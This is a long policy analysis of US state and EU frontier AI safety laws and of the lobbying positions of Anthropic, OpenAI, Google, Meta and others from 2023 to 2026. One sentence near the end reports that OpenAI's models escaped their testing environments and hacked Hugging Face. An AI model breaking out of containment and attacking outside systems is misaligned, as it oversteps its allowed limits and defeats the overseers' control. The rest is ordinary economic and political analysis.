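The makers of open-weight models are important competitors because anyone can run their models, which limits what closed developers can charge. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

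The state laws neither prohibit open weights nor exempt them. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer needs the same transparency report as for a closed model. The required cybersecurity measures cover only "unreleased" weights, so releasing them deliberately does not break the rule. Amazon can therefore publish a model's weights for about the same compliance cost as keeping them private.

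The think tank interface explains that the European rules exempt open-source models from the transparency requirements unless they pose systemic risk. If a model does pose such a risk, its provider must reduce it. A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor use, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of these things once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. The developer may therefore have to do more before release to reach the same level of safety, which would raise its costs even if the paperwork were the same.

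Chinese developers can fall under the state laws if they offer models in the United States. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have enough revenue to be large developers. Coverage also depends on whether a company's models use enough computing, which is uncertain for these three and for smaller companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

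A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of text, that the model processes. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. The same calculation gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025. Newer models have probably used more, especially for reinforcement learning, and some may have crossed the European threshold. But Chinese developers have shown they can compete using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

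New York's original bill included a "distillation clause" that extended coverage to smaller models derived from large ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and it is a cheap way to catch up. The final law omits the clause. It could have covered some efficient competitors that fall below the computing threshold, although the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing.

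Even if a Chinese model crosses the thresholds, a state attorney general may struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American staff or assets. Some of the American developers' closest competitors are among the companies that can most easily ignore the laws.

### How exempt companies could still lose

One reply critics make to the argument that the laws exempt small companies is that large developers will pass their duties on to customers. Airia (2026), a company that sells compliance software, predicts that the Illinois requirements "will flow downstream through contracts and procurement". Airia has an interest in persuading businesses that they need its product, but the prediction is reasonable, because a developer with 72 hours to report an incident may want its business customers to keep records and alert it quickly.

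The financial cost of this to customers should be tiny. If a developer recovered $10 million through its prices on $50 billion of sales, a customer would pay an extra two cents on every $100. Burdensome contract terms are a greater concern, because some customers sell products that compete with the developer's own. Vipra and Korinek warn that the companies that make the leading models could extend their power into the markets for applications. A developer could use a safety law as an excuse to demand access to a competing customer's records. The customer could switch to an open-weight model, but that model would be some months behind the leading ones.

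The thresholds may also fall. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that set them. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day need additional legislation. But the department cannot change the thresholds itself, and under the act its recommendations must keep the heavier duties for "well-resourced" developers.

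A fixed threshold can cover more companies even if nobody lowers it. Critics of SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, worried that a computing threshold would become obsolete (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). As computing gets cheaper, routine projects may exceed the threshold, while dangerous models trained more efficiently stay below it. The $500 million revenue test now protects small companies whose routine projects exceed the threshold, but it does nothing about dangerous models that stay below it.

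Investors might account for future duties long before a start-up has to comply. Suppose a start-up worth $1 billion has a 10 percent chance of becoming a large developer in five years, and would then pay $10 million a year for ten years to comply. An investor who discounts future money by 20 percent a year would value that expected cost at about $2 million today. This is 0.2 percent of the company's value, which would not change the decision to invest. But if the investor expected future rules to cost $1 billion a year, the expected cost would be about $200 million today, a fifth of the company's value.

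The behaviour of investors suggests that some worry a mild law will be the first step towards a severe one. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, an announcement from the RAISE Act's sponsor, describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". Yet the bill would never have covered most of the start-ups that venture capitalists fund. Some of these investors also own shares in large developers, so their opposition may have been partly about present costs.

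### Proposals that would burden rivals more

**Licensing.** Under a licensing system, a developer would need government approval before releasing a model and perhaps before training it. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a system, based on how the US government certifies aircraft. A developer would apply for authorisation to train a model above a computing threshold and agree on safety requirements with the regulator during training. It would then have to run experiments showing that the model met those requirements before it could sell the model. *Certified Safe* cites OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as public supporters of approval regulation.

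The review would affect competition mainly through delay. A start-up that spends $50 million a month on staff and computing would spend $300 million during a six-month review, and might have nothing to sell. An established developer could keep selling the models it had already licensed. Here the fixed cost could be large enough to keep a newcomer out, as in the entry example. *Certified Safe* itself lists competition and regulatory overhead among the difficulties of its proposal.

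**Limits on open weights.** A rule that required developers to be able to monitor or withdraw their models would effectively ban open weights, because open-weight developers could not comply however much they spent. Closed developers could comply at almost no extra cost. They would also gain a great deal from removing these competitors, since the best open-weight model is only three months behind.

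Critics say Amodei wants something close to this. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller lists "open-source restrictions" as the first part of Amodei's programme. As evidence, he combines Amodei's remark to the Senate that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path" with a June 2026 essay in which, by Miller's account, Amodei asked for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests.

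Amodei made the remark in July 2023, in testimony where he also said that small and medium open-source models had a place and that those released by then posed limited risks. He was concerned about much larger ones. The sentence that Miller quotes from the 2026 essay compares the most powerful future AI systems to "weaponizable nuclear materials" and does not mention open weights. The proposal, as Miller reports it, would apply a test to frontier models in general, including Anthropic's.

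Such a test could still be much harder for open-weight models to pass. Users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so a careful evaluator would have to judge what the model could do without them. A closed model and an open one with identical capabilities might then get different results. Those results would reflect a real difference in risk, but they would also help Anthropic, which does not publish the weights of its leading models.

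Miller also argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation costs €101,000 to €410,000, which any company training a frontier model could probably afford. A ten-person start-up could not easily pay that, but it would not normally train such a model. Whether testing became a barrier to entry would depend more on how long it took and which models it covered than on its price.

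**Chip export controls.** The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic has called for strict controls. Jon Decker of the advocacy group American Commitment thinks Anthropic supports these controls, among other measures, to hold back competitors (*Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

Export controls fit the theory of raising rivals' costs better than the state safety laws do. They make computing scarcer for Chinese developers, which raises the cost of training models and serving customers from data centres in China. American AI developers pay nothing to comply. In the earlier example with two firms, a rule that adds 1 to only the rival's per-unit cost raises the firm's profit from 16 to 18.8.

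The advantage is smaller where Chinese companies publish their models' weights. An American company can download Kimi and run it on chips in the United States, where export controls don't raise its costs. The controls can still slow the training of Kimi's next version. Miller adds that the controls have led China to invest billions in its own chip industry, so the advantage may shrink over time. Supporters of the controls also have security reasons that don't depend on Anthropic's profits.

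Regulators could combine these tools. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on joining a regulatory scheme. Foreign developers that ignore a state's penalties would then have to comply, at least while they needed American chips. It would also give the regulator, and any company with influence over it, the power to decide who could compete.

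### How much the economic motive can explain

The low cost of complying with the state laws weakens the economic explanation for supporting them, but does not rule it out. If compliance costs are too low to drive out rivals, they are also too low to deter a developer from supporting the laws. For example, a developer with $50 billion in revenue that keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit would recover $10 million in compliance costs by selling $20 million more. That is a 0.04 percent increase in sales, which a short delay at one competitor might provide.

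A gain this small would hardly justify a serious lobbying campaign, and a developer could not count on it. The laws exempt start-ups, barely inconvenience the other large developers and leave out many Chinese models. A company that supports them for commercial reasons more likely wants to help its reputation or avoid stricter or less uniform rules. It might also expect the laws to lead to licensing or limits on open weights. Its position on licensing and open-weight limits is therefore better evidence of whether it wants to burden rivals than its support for SB 53 is.

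## Which AI safety rules did developers back or fight when they were proposed?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress in May 2023 to consider licensing, the rule most likely to hold back his company's rivals, but he argued against it two years later.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Developers would test these models before release, have outsiders test them too, and publish the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Altman told the Senate subcommittee that an agency should grant the licences and be able to revoke them. He also said new rules should not slow down smaller companies or open-source developers.

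Microsoft endorsed licensing for the most capable models later that month. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred that existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. Google could have paid for licences as easily as OpenAI, so the cost of complying does not explain why the two companies disagreed.

When Altman testified again in May 2025, he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Licensing had been his "number one" recommendation in 2023, as GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* pointed out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also urged senators to take a hands-off approach, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

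In 2023 senators wanted to know how to rein in AI, but by 2025, under President Trump, their priority had shifted to building it faster. A commentary in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood.

OpenAI's competitive position had changed too. In May 2023 it had the best model available, GPT-4, and licensing might have slowed its rivals. By 2025 Google, Anthropic and xAI had comparable models and could have obtained licences just as easily, while Chinese developers could have kept publishing open-weight models without a licence. A developer that cared only about profit might therefore have supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025, so the reversal does not show whether Altman was sincere the first time.

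### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut such a model down, and test whether it could help cause mass casualties or a major cyberattack. The state could have sued a developer over inadequate precautions before any harm occurred.

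Anthropic (2024) wrote to the legislature on 23 July that it did not support the bill as it stood. Its own safety framework was less than a year old, and it had found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that state agencies would prescribe the wrong precautions. It proposed that developers write their own protocols and share liability for any catastrophe that a poor protocol helped cause.

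Wiener amended the bill in August, removing a perjury penalty and a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the amended bill also no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill and with SB 53, the law California passed a year later.

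| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Removed, but another agency took over some of its powers | No such division |
| No perjury penalty | Removed | None |
| 15 days to report an incident | Still 72 hours | 15 days |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks still required | None |
| Shared liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Included | Not included |

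By 2025 Anthropic had got almost everything it asked for, except the liability it had offered to accept.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. The company thought the burden was feasible "for companies like ours" and complained that some competitors had no safety protocol or only a vague one. It still worried that the bill's mandatory audits might miss the core safety issues. Five days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill more clearly, although he called it a "tough call" (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

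OpenAI publicly opposed the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because they affect national security and because differing state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, as OpenAI's most specific complaint was that state agencies would oversee protocols for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, which it considered a federal responsibility.

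Google claimed the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta objected that the bill put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" in a June letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Microsoft told KQED it had taken no position, although The Markup lists it among the companies that sent lawmakers lengthy letters about the bill.

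Investors fought SB 1047 as well. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Few of those founders could have afforded to train a model the bill covered, but many relied on free models from companies such as Meta and feared losing them. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

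### The European code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The AI Act binds providers whether or not they sign, but signing gives them a simpler way to show they comply.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though Google warned that it could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Companies that refused still had to obey the act, so signing the code is much weaker evidence of support than endorsing a bill.

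OpenAI then tried to use the European code to limit what California could require of it. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was about to sign the code and was already working with a federal agency, so it would have had little more to do in California. Lehane also asked the state to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies could bear more easily.

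The California bill under discussion was SB 53, also by Wiener. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it, and was the only major developer to support it publicly before it passed. Anthropic (2025) wrote that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without the bill, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

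Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, lobbied against SB 53, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the path it offered towards consistency with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Safety advocates had also wanted outside audits, but the final law did not include them, according to MultiState. In its endorsement, Anthropic suggested several ways to strengthen the law later, but not audits.

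New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Anthropic took no official position at the time, but its co-founder Jack Clark worried that some definitions were too broad and that the state could impose large fines for minor violations. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that brought the act into line with SB 53 dropped this ban. New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act after Governor Hochul signed it with amendments agreed. Both also called for federal legislation.

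### Illinois in 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic supported competing bills in Illinois (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability when AI killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The law professor Gabriel Weil described this as near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

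Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 3261. SB 3261 required safety and child protection plans and a system for reporting incidents, and it made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

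By May both companies supported a third bill, SB 315, which combined the California and New York rules with a yearly compliance audit. It passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0.

The audit was the main point of dispute. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, testified against it for the trade association NetChoice, arguing that neither the auditors developers would need nor the standards to be applied existed. Two other trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, told legislators that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold exempts such companies, but Kudon said that amount was "actually not that much money" in an industry growing so fast.

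Legislators amended the bill in response to requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and the safety group Secure AI. According to a report carried by CNHI, the changes postponed a deadline from 2027 to 2028, specified who could perform an audit, protected confidential information and made clear that the act created no civil liability. They also added duties, including the disclosure statements and fees that New York requires.

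Anthropic accepted some terms it had previously resisted. In 2024 it told California that a 72-hour reporting deadline would distract people dealing with an incident, and SB 315 has the same deadline.

OpenAI praised the audits in a Daily Herald opinion article after Governor Pritzker signed the law. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits among the core elements that other states should copy, but warned of "policy creep" if states went further. Forkast (2026) reported that OpenAI endorsed four more California bills in September, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

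### Who supported what

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support after amendments | Signed | Support | No position, then acceptance after passage | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposition | Signed | Sought an alternative, then acceptance after passage | Acceptance after passage | Support |
| Google | Opposition | Signed, with criticism | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
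| Meta | Opposition | Refused | Acceptance after passage | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No position | Signed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| xAI | Support from Musk | Signed one chapter | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A company whose position is listed as "unknown" may still have lobbied privately or through a trade association. Google and Meta, for example, have both belonged to NetChoice, which opposed SB 315. But Bos noted that her testimony did not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice's members, so the association's opposition does not establish either company's position.

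### Do these positions fit the economic theory?

By August 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks similar to the protocols that SB 1047 would have required, but only Anthropic came close to supporting the bill. xAI had not published a framework, yet its owner supported the bill. If developers had wanted these rules to raise their rivals' costs, the largest and best-prepared companies should have backed them together. Under Macedoni and Weinberger's model, Google should have been the most in favor of a new fixed cost, because it had far more revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI.

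Large firms in Singla's data mostly supported rules that also affected small firms, but OpenAI and Anthropic wanted legislators to exempt small firms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that his company did not want to "stifle competition or even just be accused" of doing so. Their support for an exemption is only modest evidence against a competitive motive, because most exempt start-ups are customers of the large developers more than rivals, and a bill that covered them would have been much harder to pass.

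Developers also tended to support bills after legislators had removed the most demanding parts. In Kennard's model, a company that can comply more cheaply than its rivals lobbies for a stricter rule. But Anthropic spent the summer of 2024 asking for a looser rule, and OpenAI accepted the California and New York laws only after they had passed without audit requirements.

Illinois is the exception, because both companies backed SB 315 even though it added a major duty. They already had to meet most of its other requirements in California and would soon have to meet them in New York. The main new expense was the audit, which would not begin until 2028. A third state with nearly identical rules also brought OpenAI closer to the uniform national standard it wanted.

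The theory fits Anthropic better than it fits the industry as a whole. A developer that already pays for precautions gains if its competitors have to pay for them too. Anthropic wrote what it called the industry's first safety framework, then endorsed a law that required its competitors to have one. This matches the order in Grey's model, in which a firm invests first and lobbies afterwards.

But that gain would have been small. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices, so the law added little to its main competitors' costs. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had described transparency as potentially "low-cost, high-impact" in its response to the experts advising Newsom on AI.

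### Why did similar companies take opposite sides?

Differences in business model explain Meta's choices best. SB 1047 could have made Meta liable for what others did with models it had released openly, and Meta argued that fear of such liability would stop developers from releasing open models. Meta accepted SB 53, which creates no such liability and treats open and closed models almost alike. Business model explains less of the difference between Google and Anthropic, since both sell access to closed models. Google may be warier of setting a precedent because states might also regulate its search, advertising and many other products.

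The dispute over SB 3444 and SB 3261 may also reflect differences between the two companies' users. OpenAI has allowed teenagers to use ChatGPT, while Anthropic has required users of its own app to be adults, so liability for harm to children would probably have cost OpenAI much more. SB 3261 gave Anthropic a clearer competitive reason for support than any other bill described here, although nothing on the record shows that this was why Anthropic backed it. OpenAI's preferred bill, SB 3444, does not fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, because its liability shield would have lowered costs for every frontier developer.

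OpenAI's positions have followed politics in Washington more closely than Anthropic's have. Altman proposed licensing when President Biden's administration was considering AI rules. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported. But OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill in 2026 even though the Trump administration opposed state AI laws, so a wish to please the White House cannot explain that endorsement.

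Federal officials were by then intervening in releases without a settled procedure. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners and released them widely in July only after the government approved, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic briefly had to disable two models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. Lehane complained that month about an "undefined federal process". These events may have made OpenAI value predictable rules more, but it backed SB 315 in May, before the wide release of GPT-5.6.

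In September 2026, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had earlier called mandatory approval disastrous. A voluntary review is different, but it may be hard to refuse when officials can restrict a model's release.

Employees' opinions seem to have had limited influence, at least at OpenAI. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September 2024 employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement supporting SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill anyway. Anthropic may have been more sensitive to its employees' opinions, because it recruits many people who worry about catastrophic risks and might lose some of them if it fought every safety bill.

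Reputation with customers and the public may matter more after an accident. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills after its models escaped their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Forkast's view, the incident sped up OpenAI's move towards regulation. Mattel had a similar reason to ask for mandatory toy testing after its lead paint recalls. OpenAI, however, presented the endorsements as part of its strategy to build a national standard through the states.

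Sincere concern about risk is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's record. It has supported some form of mandatory safety framework since 2024, including when most of the industry opposed one. Its opposition to SB 3444 is stronger evidence of that concern, because the bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic too, and a company interested only in profit would have had little reason to reject it. But experts told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic gave up little by opposing it and could contrast itself with OpenAI.

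## Once AI safety laws existed, did developers defend them?

A company can defend a law as a floor by resisting attempts to repeal or weaken it, as a developer would by lobbying to keep Illinois's yearly audit. It can also defend a law as a ceiling by resisting anything stricter, for example by urging other states to require a yearly audit and nothing more. Many companies do both, as the rural electric cooperatives did with the mercury limits.

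Preemption comes in the same two forms. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, and a federal ceiling forbids them. Congress could set a ceiling stricter than any state's law, so when a developer supports a federal ceiling, we need to know how strict the federal law would be and how easily the government could tighten it later.

### The moratorium and the executive order

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, before any state had passed a frontier safety law. The House of Representatives approved, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years.

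Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state AI laws. In a newspaper article that June, Amodei sympathised with worries about inconsistent state laws but called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to *In 10 years, all bets are off*. He asked Congress and the White House for a national transparency standard instead, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported, and accepted that it could later supersede state laws. So Anthropic was defending the states' power to act until Congress did, and it was already willing to accept limits on state laws in exchange for federal transparency requirements.

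Most of the industry leaned toward blocking state AI laws. OpenAI had asked for a federal override in March. The Financial Times reported at the time that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt the moratorium.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. State attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors had objected to the moratorium, and a compromise between two Republican senators had just collapsed. Anthropic's opposition was unusual for a developer, but it is unlikely to have decided such a lopsided vote.

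Supporters of preemption then needed more votes, because a budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority but most other bills need 60 votes. LawAI, a legal research institute, calculated that Republicans would need the support of seven Democratic senators, and expected the effort to fail. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed in December 2025.

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. The order could not repeal those laws. In it, Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. California's SB 53 was due to take effect three weeks later, so developers had already done much of the work to prepare for it.

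OpenAI, Google and Meta had all argued for national rules in place of state ones, and the order was meant to move policy that way. Yet OpenAI welcomed New York's RAISE Act about a week later. This was a mild defence of minimum safety rules, and OpenAI gave up little by offering it, because the amended act added few duties to those it already had in California.

In early December 2026, Amodei described Anthropic's part in these fights in a long reply to a critic on X, which the Chinese news site Phoenix translated in full in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic spent 2025 and 2026 mostly on the defensive and put substantial resources into fighting each attempt at preemption, with most of this work done in private. He also thinks this work is part of the reason some government departments have treated the company with hostility. Outsiders can check some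 of the political spending but not the private lobbying.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest fund belonged to Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that began in August 2025 and supports a national framework to replace state AI laws. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

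The table shows what each side had announced by February 2026, nine months before the elections.

| Source of money | Recipient | Amount | Position on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Leading the Future | $125 million | Replace them with national rules |
| Meta | Its own committees | $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
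| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million | Keep them unless Congress passes strong safeguards |

OpenAI was not one of Leading the Future's announced donors, so Brockman's donations are better evidence of his own views than of the company's policy. Still, OpenAI's president was paying to unseat the politicians behind state laws while OpenAI was endorsing some of those laws.

Anthropic's $20 million donation is the most any developer is known to have spent in support of minimum safety rules. It is twice the deliberately high estimate used earlier for complying with all the state laws, which was $10 million a year. Neither Anthropic's own compliance costs nor the small burden on its rivals easily explains the donation.

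Recruitment may be a better commercial explanation. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. Standing by while Congress cancels safety laws that Anthropic endorsed could damage that reputation. Public First Action has other aims, including export controls on chips, so not all of the money went to defending state laws.

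Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill, although the White House may resist. This probably makes an override with no federal safeguards less likely. Elections depend on many things besides AI, so it would be rash to credit the result to either side's spending.

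### Massachusetts and the 120-day evaluation

All of these attacks threatened the floor. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate tested how developers would react to a higher one.

The Massachusetts Senate put its AI rules in a large economic development bill. The rules resemble those of California, New York and Illinois, but they would also require independent evaluation of large developers, which no state has yet done. The amendment containing this requirement, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), sets up three kinds of check.

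The developer would first write its own risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models it has released and any more capable ones it uses only internally. For each type of catastrophic risk, the developer would have to estimate the danger that remains after its safeguards and give enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. Each update would compare the risk with the estimate in the previous report.

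Outside evaluators would then make their own assessment. The developer would have to engage one within 30 days of publishing each risk report, and to have an evaluation done at least once every 120 days, or about three times a year. Evaluators would:

- assess each type of catastrophic risk, taking account of what the models can do and how well the safeguards work;
- assess how far the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes the risks larger or harder to monitor;
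- review the developer's risk report, including what it has redacted, and state where they disagree with it.

They would have access to the developer's most capable models and, like Illinois's auditors, to unredacted documents. They would have to publish their findings within 30 days of delivering them.

The third check is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.

The developer would choose and normally pay the evaluators, which creates a conflict of interest. The amendment tries to limit this conflict with independence rules much like those for Illinois's auditors. An evaluator would have to tell the state's attorney general about its funding and its other work for the company. The attorney general would also write standards for evaluators and look into licensing them, and could publish ratings of their work.

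The evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to prepare the plan for standards. The first evaluators might therefore start work before anyone had decided what qualifies them. NetChoice made a similar objection to the Illinois audit, but Illinois gave developers until 2028.

Anthropic supports the provision. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and argues that states should adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. Anthropic has been treating SB 53 as a minimum, and Amodei has since written that its passage allowed the company to pursue stronger bills in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana.

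On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI sent letters asking the negotiators and Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules, not to go beyond the Illinois standard, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Google also opposes the provision, The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported.

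OpenAI mainly argues that different rules in different states cause confusion without making anyone safer, and that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers fear. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's work on state policy, told Ryan that the Illinois audit is like a yearly car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluation is like taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

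Fowler's comparison is fair about the depth of the work. The argument about delay is weaker, because the amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Evaluations could still cause delay indirectly, since the engineers who answer an evaluator's questions are often the people preparing the next model, and a company might hesitate to release a model shortly before a critical report.

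Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Future Society's highest estimate for an outside evaluation is €410,000, so three a year would cost about €1.2 million. The Massachusetts evaluations are broader and might cost several times as much, but OpenAI could still easily afford them.

Amodei writes in his November essay that Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, whose access to the company is similar to an employee's. A law requiring similar scrutiny of other developers would therefore probably require less change at Anthropic than at OpenAI or Google. But Anthropic would still have to publish criticism of its own models three times a year, and it could lose customers if the findings were unfavourable.

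OpenAI would support raising every state's minimum safety requirements to the same level, provided that level was also the maximum. This is not simply opposition to regulation, since Massachusetts has no frontier safety law and copying Illinois would give it minimum requirements.

### Where the Massachusetts bill stands

On 8 July the House passed its version of the economic development bill, which has no rules for frontier AI, by 148 votes to 2. The Senate passed its own version on 24 July. Since 30 July a committee of three representatives and three senators, including Finegold, has been trying to reconcile the two.

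*Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported on 6 December that the committee had still not agreed. A few days earlier, the chair of the House budget committee had said that lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills in negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Lawmakers can now hold formal votes on such bills after the former deadline at the end of July (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Any compromise must still pass both chambers by the end of the session on 5 January, or the bill will fail.

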